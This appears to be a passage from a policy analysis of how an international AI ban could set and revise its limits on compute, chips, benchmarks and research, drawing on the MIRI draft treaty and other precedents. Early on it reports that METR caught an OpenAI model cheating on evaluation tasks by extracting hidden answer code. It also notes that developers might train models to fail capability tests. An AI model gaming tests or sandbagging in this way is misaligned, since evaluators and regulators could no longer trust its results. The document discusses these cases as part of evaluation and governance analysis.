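Test results can also be hard to interpret. In June, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

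Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. A treaty banning models with a time horizon above 24 hours would have allowed Sol on the first count and banned it on the other two. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, but it still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a sensible way to advise a regulator, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept it as proof that a model was legal.

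Tests also become too easy as models improve. Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark contains its hardest problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. The best model scored about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent about 14 months later, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). In between, GPT-5 Pro scored 13 per cent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), GPT-5.2 Pro 31 per cent (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*) and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 per cent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

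Astra's score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because the test had changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed 7 more, leaving 43. Errors in an answer key cause correct solutions to be marked wrong, so fixing them can suddenly raise a model's score. A treaty that banned models above a given score would have to specify the version of the test.

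After Astra, Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. Harder tests are already available. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested models on 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem for each model. Astra solved two of them (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none.

Saturation matters less for a ban than for a ranking of the newest models, because a treaty's tests only have to separate models just below the danger threshold from models just above it. It does no harm if much stronger models all get full marks. Leaked questions would be a bigger problem. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4. This gave its models no obvious advantage, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the 28 and 55 per cent of the 20 that OpenAI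 had not seen. But a developer facing a ban would want its model to fail, and knowing the questions would make it much easier to train the model to do so.

### Limits that move with the frontier

A relative threshold compares models with one another. For example, a regulator could apply its strictest rules to any model within five points of the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative. Under either rule, the regulator would need a current ranking but would never have to revise the threshold.

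Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points on the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, so the five-point rule would cover all three. But the ranking depends on the subject. Fable 5.1 leads Astra on software engineering by 167 to 164, while Astra holds the record in mathematics, so developers would argue about which benchmarks belonged in the index.

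A ban that allowed any model weaker than the current strongest one would defeat its own purpose, because each stronger model, including an illegal one, would raise the limit for everyone else. Drafters would have to tie the limit to a fixed date, for example by forbidding any model stronger than the best one that existed when the treaty entered into force.

A fixed reference model would have one advantage over a fixed test score. If the questions leaked, inspectors could write new ones and give them to both the reference model and the new model. They would need a working copy of the reference model, which its developer might not want to hand over, and an agreed test harness for both. They could also run the comparison only after the new model had been trained. And the rule would permit everything up to the best existing system, whereas Scher and colleagues set their limit a little below the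 compute of leading models to leave a margin for better algorithms.

### Limits on chips

A ban can also limit hardware, like the MIRI draft's rule on clusters larger than 16 H100s. The draft measures capacity in operations per second, so a faster chip uses up more of the allowance and nobody has to keep a list of chip models. The rule also doesn't depend on a definition of an AI chip, which helps because Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and others.

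Inspectors can count chips before anyone trains a model on them, so a hardware limit suits a ban better than capability tests do. Lower limits are harder to enforce, though. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because anything lower would be even harder to enforce. As a precedent, they mention the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

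Better software weakens this limit as quickly as it weakens a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues already say that the limit might have to fall, perhaps to eight. The companion website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a related version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which notes that 16 is twice the number the book gave as clearly safe. If the limit fell to one or two chips, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computer owners.

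### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law define which developers it covers instead of which models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than 1 billion dollars on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules would then apply to everything the company does, including how it protects its algorithmic secrets, what it does with models before release and how it combines many small models. A limit on a single model's training could miss all of these. American law often regulates banks this way, with duties that depend on the bank's size. Drug regulators instead approve products one at a time, which works because drug development changes little from year to year.

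A definition based on companies should need updating less often, since the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. Legislators without technical training can also follow changes in companies more easily than changes in models. A company could try to hide its size by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think such attempts would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

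This approach leaves out companies that spend less than the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for large companies may not be enough once dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they don't have a very good answer for that case. This gap is acceptable in regulation meant to learn about the newest risks, but not in a ban. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a company could do more than a thousand runs at the MIRI draft's upper limit before its spending reached the billion-dollar trigger. The trigger would also be hard to apply to a military laboratory with a secret budget.

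Under a ban, inspectors could still use a company's size to help decide where to look hardest. The MIRI draft similarly allows the United States and China to place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations, including ones that used to do AI research.

### Banning the research that weakens the limits

Limits on compute and chips would last longer if training methods stopped improving. Article VIII of the MIRI draft therefore restricts research that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". It also covers training methods that work outside monitored facilities, better ways of manufacturing AI chips and more efficient chip designs. A division of the CTB would classify each activity as controlled (monitored) or banned. Parties could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research.

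Scher and colleagues say restrictions on research are normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons for making an exception. First, ordinary progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those. Second, a sudden advance as large as the transformer could undermine the treaty with little warning. Third, other approaches to AI might need far less compute than today's methods, which would make limits on training runs almost irrelevant. These are good reasons, and a research ban is the only measure discussed here that would slow the progress that makes the definitions go out of date.

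It is hard to word a ban that covers enough research without covering too much. The MIRI draft restricts only research with large effects, but much progress comes from small steps. Five successive improvements that each save 20 per cent of the compute would together cut the total to about a third. The sister draft on the If Anyone Builds It site restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more capable or more efficient, as well as research into any kind of AI beyond machine learning. That would cover the small steps, but it could also cover a student who finds a better way to clean training data.

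Ball and Ramakrishnan identify another problem with regulating dangerous algorithms directly. The algorithms would be hard to describe in advance, and a precise description could give valuable secrets to foreign rivals. A public list of banned research topics would have the same weakness.

Enforcement would depend on watching people. Under Article IX of the MIRI draft, officials could interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics and track their employment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge. Governments could probably keep track of the companies' technical staff, but not of everyone with basic technical knowledge. This matters because small developers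 made some of the fastest efficiency gains Mertens and colleagues found.

The draft's list of approved techniques for runs above 10^22 FLOP could be easier to enforce, because inspectors would check the training code. It would also be safer when out of date, because it would exclude new methods until the CTB added them, whereas an outdated list of banned methods would allow them. Developers could still try new methods in smaller runs without approval.

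How much a ban harms science depends on how well officials can separate general methods from their applications. The MIRI draft permits and encourages work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. But a better training method for general-purpose models may also produce better medical software, and its inventor may not know at first which use will matter most. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within it.

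Limits on publishing and teaching also raise questions of free expression. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen, unless the government decided otherwise. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule. The government also used export controls on military goods to restrict private work on cryptography until 1996.

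These cases show that a democracy can restrict technical information, but not that it can do so in a field as large and open as machine learning. A ban might last longer if researchers consent to it. Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference drew up voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. Scher and colleagues expect that most AI researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so new social norms could do much to prevent banned research.

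They admit that tracking researchers could help authoritarian governments, but argue that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten liberty much more. This will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, though others may see it as accepting a certain loss of freedom to guard against an uncertain one.

### A text in layers

An AI treaty modeled on the CWC could have a broad prohibition, a technical annex and a separate line for monitoring. The table gives possible wording for each.

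| Layer | Possible wording | If nobody updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad prohibition | No party may develop superintelligence by any means, or train general-purpose AI at a scale or with methods that its declared purpose does not justify | It still applies, but parties disagree about its meaning |
| Technical annex | A run above 10^24 FLOP, or one that uses an unapproved method, counts as a breach | The number becomes too loose and the list of methods too strict |
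| Monitoring line | Parties declare all runs above 10^22 FLOP and all clusters larger than 16 H100s | Inspectors no longer see some dangerous runs |

The MIRI draft already has parts of this structure. Article I forbids developing superintelligence by any means, and Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, and a ban on only the finished system would come too late. Article I therefore also forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, but only "as described in this Agreement", so the scope of this prohibition depends on the limits in the other articles.

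The draft links the broad clause to the numerical limits with a presumption. If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the parties assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. Below the limits, an accuser would have to show that the developer intended to do so. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP that used much better methods could therefore breach Article I, but the accuser would probably need a leaked plan or a whistleblower to prove it.

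Drafters could strengthen the broad clause by copying more of the CWC's general purpose criterion. The criterion's toxicity test is the hardest part to copy, because chemists can measure how toxic a compound is, but no comparable measurement exists for a model that nobody has trained yet.

Purpose is also a weak test for general-purpose AI. A company training a stronger assistant can truthfully say that doctors, programmers and AI researchers will all use it. The company might also create something dangerous by accident, which is a main reason the MIRI draft forbids steps towards superintelligence as well as the final product. A broad AI clause would therefore have to cover the risks a developer takes as well as its intentions.

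The rule that types and quantities must fit the purpose is probably the most useful part to adapt. A model that reads X-rays needs much less compute than a general assistant. A standing technical advisory body could publish the scale and methods that each permitted purpose normally requires. A developer that went far beyond them would have to explain why, even if its run was below the limit in the annex. The body would also have to update these norms, but an outdated norm would do less damage than an outdated limit because a developer that went beyond it would only have to answer questions.

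Words such as "general-purpose", "materially advance" and even "artificial intelligence" would remain somewhat vague. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. Vague words are riskier in this treaty than in most, because the If Anyone Builds It draft would let parties respond to credible evidence of a breach with cyber operations or, as a last resort, military action against AI hardware. A government should not be able to justify an air strike with its own reading of "materially advance". Drafters could reserve such measures for breaches of the annex's numerical limits and let the broad clause lead only to questions, inspections and a pause.

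The monitoring threshold can be much lower than the ban threshold, because setting it too low adds paperwork for developers but forbids nothing. If training became three times as efficient each year, every tenfold reduction in the monitoring threshold would give the parties about two more years before dangerous runs fell below it. If training became sixteen times as efficient each year, the same reduction would give them about ten months. The gain is smaller in practice, because 16 unmonitored chips could complete a run of 10^21 FLOP in less than a day, and inspectors would have to trust the owner to declare it.

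Layers would limit the damage when a change to the annex comes late, though the annex would need changing no less often. Scher and colleagues suggest leaving many of the numbers out of the main agreement, much as each country settled the details of its nuclear inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The parties could then change a number without renegotiating the prohibition.

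## What procedure could change an AI ban's limits in time?

Putting an AI ban's numbers in an annex makes them easier to change, but somebody still has to decide on each change. The MIRI draft agreement has the most detailed rules for this. In an emergency, they would work far faster than the procedures of the CWC or the BWC, because one official could cut the limit on training compute in a day. But a month later, the United States or China could undo the cut by declining to approve it.

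### Who can change a limit under the MIRI draft

Article III sets up two bodies, the Executive Council and the CTB. The Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the CTB's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. The CTB does the technical work and, through its Director-General, proposes changes to technical definitions and inspection methods. The Council decides by consensus, and each of its members can veto any CTB decision.

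Lawyers could read the rules for ordinary changes in two ways. Under Article IV the CTB "may modify" the compute limits, and under Article XIV it may change definitions subject to the Council's veto. Under that wording, a change would stand unless a member objected. Under Article III, however, the CTB only proposes changes, and a proposal usually needs somebody to accept it. If silence counts as acceptance, a distracted or undecided government cannot hold up a revision by doing nothing, although it can still stop one with a single objection. The draft sets no deadline for a veto, so developers might not know for months whether a new limit would last.

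A separate rule covers urgent changes, which MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account on the institute's website, calls emergency updates. Where inaction "poses a security risk", the Director-General may immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can refuse. An urgent cut could therefore be easier to stop than an ordinary one, because it ends if the Council does nothing. The draft does not forbid the Director-General from issuing the same cut again every thirty days, but either member could probably veto the new cut, and the two together could dismiss the Director-General.

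The draft is inconsistent about whether the CTB can change the limits on research. Article VIII restricts work on better training methods and chips, and one of its clauses lets the CTB modify the boundaries through the process in Article III. The emergency rule in Article III covers these boundaries too. But Article III's list of articles for which the CTB may propose new definitions runs from IV to X and omits VIII. The list in Article XIV also omits it. This is probably a slip, because the If Anyone Builds It draft includes Article VIII in both places, and the list in Article XIV only gives examples. Still, a government that disliked a new research restriction could argue that the Director-General may impose it for thirty days, but that only a formal amendment can make it permanent.

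The evidence for revisions would come mainly from tests. Under Article XIII, the CTB may require its officials to evaluate any model that a developer trains in a declared run, and the results help it decide whether to revise the limits on training, clusters, chip use and research. Other governments could learn which tests the officials ran and perhaps see a summary, but would not get the model. The Director-General may publish details if that seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, which gives the office some leverage over a reluctant Council member. Scher and colleagues also want the CTB to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much more capable.

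Larger revisions follow Article XIV. The Council can amend any part of the agreement by consensus, without ratification by anyone else. Other parties can only recommend amendments. The Council must hold a review conference every three years and invite all other parties. Scher and colleagues chose three years instead of the five customary under the BWC and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they accept that the interval may need to be shorter still.

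### A sudden tenfold gain

Suppose a new training method cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold, somewhat more than the 7.2-fold saving that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer. To keep capability at the same level, the Director-General would have to lower the general limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, the limit on retraining old models from 10^23 to 10^22, and the monitoring threshold from 10^22 to 10^21. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one or two. The emergency rule covers all four changes, so they could take effect on the day the Director-General learned of the method.

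The two governments would then have thirty days to agree. If either refused, the old limits would return, and a training run just below them could achieve what would have taken ten times as much compute when the drafters set them.

The side that wanted the cut would also carry the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent treaty proposals, cites Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A reluctant government could therefore accept every test result and still call the danger unproven. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to produce positive evidence of safety, but admit that nobody can yet fully do so. The thirty-day rule does the reverse, because the cut ends unless the Director-General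 has persuaded both governments.

Other rules would limit the damage. A new method would not be on the CTB's list of approved techniques for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Each of these runs also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. A government that lost the argument over the limit could still block every declared run that worried it. Governments might start answering one refusal with another, but the refusals would keep the new method out of large declared runs.

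None of these safeguards applies below 10^22 FLOP, where the gain matters most for retraining. A developer with an old open model could use the new method in a run just under that threshold and get results that used to take 10^23 FLOP, the level at which MIRI set the ban on retraining. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would finish the run in about a week, and their owner would not have to tell anyone. An owner willing to break the rules could reach 10^23 FLOP on the same chips in about 73 days and get results that would have taken two years with the old methods.

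Thirty days is also too short for an emergency change to the cluster limit. A developer can stop a training run at once, but moving chips takes time. When the agreement starts, parties have 120 days to gather their clusters into declared facilities, and they must give 14 days' notice of any transfer. An emergency cut in the permitted cluster size would probably expire before most owners had moved their chips, and some would wait to see whether the Council confirmed it before moving theirs. Drafters could fix this by letting such changes last at least as long as the time owners have to move their chips.

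The If Anyone Builds It draft has the same thirty-day rule, but no single member can veto a change. Its Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If they cannot reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. With a quorum of ten, six votes would be enough.

This would be much better at keeping an urgent cut in force, but it would also let states with few AI chips outvote the two countries that have most of them. Scher and colleagues expect powerful countries to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. Both governments therefore seem more likely to accept the two-member Council, even though it would be worse at keeping such a cut in force.

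### How other drafts update their limits

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP and mandatory regulation from 10^21. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. They would acknowledge in the treaty that dangerous systems will need less compute over time because of better algorithms and new prompting techniques.

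However, the draft has no voting rule for lowering the number. It leaves adjustments to a future international agency, which the parties only promise to negotiate in good faith. Until that agency existed, the yearly conference could discuss a lower limit, but a change would normally bind only the states that accepted it. The treaty would enter into force after two ratifications, and agreement would get harder with each new member. Miotti does let any party set stricter rules at home without waiting for the others, but those rules would not protect it from a training run abroad.

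Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed use compute thresholds and generally accept the need for periodic revision. Heim and Koessler, writing about regulation, thought regulators should revise a threshold as often as "every couple of months". Diplomats who meet once a year could not do that, so treaty parties that wanted this pace would have to delegate the decision.

The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose depends less on its compute threshold. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, information security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. An out-of-date threshold would leave some models without an audit, which is a serious gap, but a pause would depend on a judgement about the model, not on its compute. According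 to the Existential Risk Observatory, which published the proposal, the treaty should ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and could not be effective without the United States and China.

The institutes would have to agree quickly for this to work. Scholefield and colleagues expect that the institutes would need to accept each other's test results, because some tests require security clearance and close access to a model, which only an institute in the developer's own country may have. An American decision to pause a Chinese model would then depend on Chinese tests.

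Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors would ban development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate controls exist. This limit has no number to update, but someone would have to assess the risk of each model. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, keeps compute limits and would have a new international commission lower them as algorithms improve. Scholefield and colleagues note that ControlAI also seems hopeful about measuring the amount and quality of training data, for which no standard method exists. Adopting such a measure later would mean changing the treaty's unit, which took the American government ten years in the case of MTOPS.

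José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend a framework convention, in which states first agree on general duties and then fill in the details through protocols. Their convention would name the likely protocols at the start and set timetables for negotiating them. This could help governments begin before they agree on much. But a protocol is normally a new treaty that each state has to join, so it would be a poor way to lower a numerical limit every few months.

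### Treaties that change their limits by vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a much faster way to tighten numerical limits. Under Article 6, expert panels assess the science, environmental effects, technology and economics at least every four years. Under Article 2, the parties can then adjust the permitted production and consumption of chemicals that the treaty already controls. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other parties. The decision binds every party without new ratification, normally six months after the UN notifies them.

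The parties used this power early. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their production of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the late 1990s. In June 1990 the parties decided to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. The 1990 adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, 251 days after the parties adopted them. Later adjustments generally took between eight and ten months to take effect.

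Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted their first amendment on the same day as the 1990 adjustments, and it entered into force 773 days later, on 10 August 1992. An AI ban could likewise let the parties lower the compute limit by vote and require ratification for a larger change, such as starting to count inference.

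The Montreal limits apply to tonnes weighted by how much each chemical harms the ozone layer, and the parties can adjust these weights too. Weights could also be useful in an AI treaty. If reinforcement learning turned out to yield far more capability per operation than pre-training, the parties could count each reinforcement learning operation several times, without renegotiating the definition of a training run.

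The ozone treaty had easier conditions than an AI ban would have. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them. It was developing substitutes, and stricter limits helped to create a market for them. Companies would have no substitute to sell under a ban on dangerous AI. The treaty's parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so it is unclear how a powerful government would react to losing a vote.

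Governments are sometimes outvoted when substances are added to the lists under the UN drug conventions. The World Health Organization's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence assesses a substance and recommends which list, if any, it should join. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, then votes. The result binds all parties to the convention, most of which have no seat on the Commission. The 1961 convention on narcotics requires a simple majority, and a new listing applies to each state when it receives the notice. The 1971 convention on psychotropic substances requires two-thirds of the members, and a new listing applies after 180 days.

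These procedures can move quickly once a case reaches the experts. The WHO committee recommended controls on carfentanil, an opioid far stronger than fentanyl, in November 2017, and the Commission voted for them four months later. The same step took nine months for the stimulant mephedrone, from June 2014 to March 2015. But Britain had already banned mephedrone in April 2010, so most of the delay came before the committee's review, as it did with Novichok agents.

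Two features of the drug system would improve the MIRI draft. First, the 1961 convention lets the Commission tell parties to control a substance provisionally until it decides, so a late decision does not end the temporary measure. Second, the 1971 convention makes the WHO's findings decisive on medical and scientific matters, while the Commission may weigh economic, social and legal ones. An AI treaty could similarly make the CTB's estimate of efficiency gains final and leave governments to argue only about the response.

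### What each delay costs

If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a limit left unchanged for *L* years becomes *g*^*L* times looser. The table shows this loosening for the procedures above and the older treaties, at threefold and sixfold yearly gains.

| Delay | Where it arises | Loosening at 3-fold a year | Loosening at 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Time the MIRI draft's Council has to confirm an emergency change | 1.09 | 1.16 |
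| 180 days | Standard wait before a change to the CWC's lists takes effect | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 251 days | Montreal Protocol, first adjustments, from adoption to effect | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 1 year | Reviews in Miotti's treaty | 3 | 6 |
| 510 days | Novichok listing, from the Council's recommendation to effect | 4.6 | 12 |
| 773 days | Montreal Protocol, first amendment | 10 | 44 |
| 3 years | Review conferences in the MIRI draft | 27 | 216 |
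| 5 years | Review conferences of the BWC | 243 | 7,776 |

A month's delay matters little when progress is gradual, so the Council would have time to examine each cut carefully. Waiting for a review conference would be far too slow, whether the yearly gain is threefold or sixfold. At a sixfold gain, runs too small to need reporting under the MIRI draft could match a prohibited run before the first conference met. To keep a limit within a factor of two of its original strictness, the parties would need a new number in force about every seven and a half months at a threefold gain, or every four and a half months at a sixfold gain. The Montreal procedure could come close to the seven-and-a-half-month pace if the parties met often enough.

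Parties can also allow for a known delay. If a vote takes 251 days to come into effect and training gets three times as efficient each year, they can set the new limit 2.1 times lower than the current evidence requires. This doesn't help with sudden jumps in efficiency. A tenfold gain loosens every limit in the table tenfold on the day developers start using it, and the limits stay that loose until a change takes effect.

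### Cuts that happen unless someone stops them

A treaty could specify that its limit falls every year. The original Montreal Protocol set dates in its text for a freeze on CFCs, then a cut of 20 per cent and later one of 50 per cent. The parties later voted to speed up the schedule. An AI ban might divide its limit by three each year unless the Executive Council agreed by consensus to skip a cut. A single government's objection would then keep the cut in place rather than block it.

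Fixed cuts can be useful without exactly matching real progress. If the limit falls by a factor *r* each year while efficiency grows by a factor *g*, the limit becomes (*g* ÷ *r*)^*n* times looser over *n* years. With threefold cuts and sixfold gains, it would be 8 times looser after three years, compared with 216 times without cuts. If efficiency only doubled each year, the limit would be about 3.4 times stricter than necessary after three years. The ban itself might slow research enough to make this second outcome likely, and people would lose some harmless models. The CTB could reduce that loss because Article IV lets it exempt specific uses, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the general limit.

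The larger difficulty is that a falling limit soon becomes too low for inspectors to enforce. After four yearly cuts, a limit that began at 10^24 FLOP would be about 1.2 × 10^22, just above the monitoring line. The parties would have to lower the monitoring line as well, and eventually the cluster size, which requires people to find and move chips. A schedule for compute alone could produce a limit that nobody could check, so the parties would have to plan inspections along with it.

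Drafters could also let an emergency cut remain in force after thirty days unless both Council members voted to reverse it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar rule, known as snapback. If one of the deal's participants complained of serious non-performance, the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no veto could prevent the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025 and declared the sanctions restored a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise this, which shows that a powerful state can still reject the outcome that a reversed default produces under the rules.

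These options all make it easier to tighten a limit than to loosen it, which fits Scher and colleagues' view that a loose limit does far more damage than a strict one. They say the draft's consensus requirement protects its limits from pressure to relax them. But as written, a single veto can also block a tighter limit. The draft already treats individual training runs differently, since either country's inspector can refuse one.

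A government might abuse a rule that favours tightening. A country that was behind in AI, or that depended less on medium-sized models, could keep a mistaken cut in force to hurt a rival. The treaty could limit this by capping emergency cuts at, say, tenfold a year and making each one lapse after twelve months unless the CTB published new evidence for it.

Mistaken restrictions can last a long time even when a simple majority could remove them. The 1961 drug convention put cannabis in its strictest category, for especially harmful drugs with little medical value. The WHO recommended removing it from that category in January 2019, and the Commission did so in December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. Heim and Koessler's reasons for raising a threshold, such as models turning out to be harmless, would apply to an AI ban too. A review conference with the power to relax a limit would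 at least force governments to look at the evidence.

### Will states accept changes they did not agree to?

Many governments would object to a procedure that lets other states change their obligations. General treaty law supports them, since an amendment binds only the states that accept it unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Montreal Protocol, the drug conventions and the CWC's simplified procedure for its lists are exceptions, in which a state consents to a way of making later changes when it joins. Governments have accepted this for chemicals and drugs, where a single change rarely threatened a major industry or the military balance, but AI companies and armed forces would have much more at stake.

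Letting governments opt out of changes would make the procedure easier to accept, but it could weaken an AI ban. Under the international whaling convention of 1946, three-quarters of the voting members can change the catch limits, but a government that objects in time is not bound. The members voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, but Norway objected and still hunts whales commercially. That exception is tolerable because one country's catch does not cancel the protection elsewhere. If the United States or China opted out of a lower compute limit, however, the other would have little reason to observe it.

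National constitutions are another obstacle. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a US appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce certain decisions of the Montreal parties about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The judges thought that treating such decisions as binding law would raise serious questions about giving legislative power to an international body. For the main limits, however, Congress had passed a law, the Clean Air Act, that requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American phase-out if the parties speed up theirs. A similar clause for an AI ban could require an American agency to apply each new limit from the CTB, so that the duty came from Congress.

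Countries other than the United States and China have the strongest complaint against the MIRI draft, because they would have to obey limits that those two can change without them and could only recommend amendments. A state may leave on 12 months' notice, but during that time it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other countries could still use force against it as a last resort if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that few governments have to agree to a rule change. The Montreal voting rule offers a compromise, because it protects two groups of countries. An AI treaty could require a two-thirds majority that includes both the United States and China for amendments, and leave urgent cuts to the faster procedure.

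Legislatures could also ratify a range of limits instead of one number. The US Senate and the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress might approve a ban at 10^24 FLOP and let the CTB lower it as far as 10^22. Any lower limit would need a new ratification. The range would last about four years at a threefold yearly gain and two and a half at a sixfold gain, though a sudden tenfold jump would use up half of it.

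## Could a technical body for AI know enough, and be trusted?

A technical body could probably learn enough to revise an AI ban's limits if the treaty let it see training records and test models inside companies. The scientific bodies that advise governments on AI today cannot demand such access. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, but the companies set the terms. Those evaluators mostly look for dangerous behaviour in models, and nobody has asked them to measure how fast training gets cheaper.

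### What the experts would need to find out

To revise a limit on training compute, experts need a current estimate of how much more efficient training becomes each year. Errors in that estimate compound. If the body assumes a threefold yearly gain and the true gain is sixteenfold, the limit will be about 5 times too loose after one year and 28 times too loose after two.

Outside researchers often have to guess a model's training compute, but a developer knows how many operations each of its runs took. It also has the results of smaller experiments that tested new methods before it used them at scale, which are the closest thing to a direct measurement of an efficiency gain.

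Some of this information does become public. The blogger thezvi mentions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had recently released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and Ho and colleagues used the same kind of measure for their 2024 estimate. To calculate *g* from such data, an outsider would also need to know how much compute was used to train each model.

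The body would also have to know how much AI research is now done by AI systems, because this could speed up efficiency gains. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and no outsider appears to have checked the figures. Even if they are correct, a regulator could not work out from them alone how much faster training methods are improving, because Claude might lead many small jobs that save little time or a few large ones that save a lot.

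In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic claim on the same subject, made in the automated research section of the company's February risk report, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. This last point would matter most to a treaty body, since a compute limit weakens as soon as research speeds up.

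### Who advises governments now

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing to an international science board for AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, despite opposition from the United States. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, its 40 members serve three-year terms and are independent of any government, institution or company.

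The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The *Preliminary Report* covers seven broad subjects, from the economy to human rights. The panel warns that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. It plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues and a second annual report for the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

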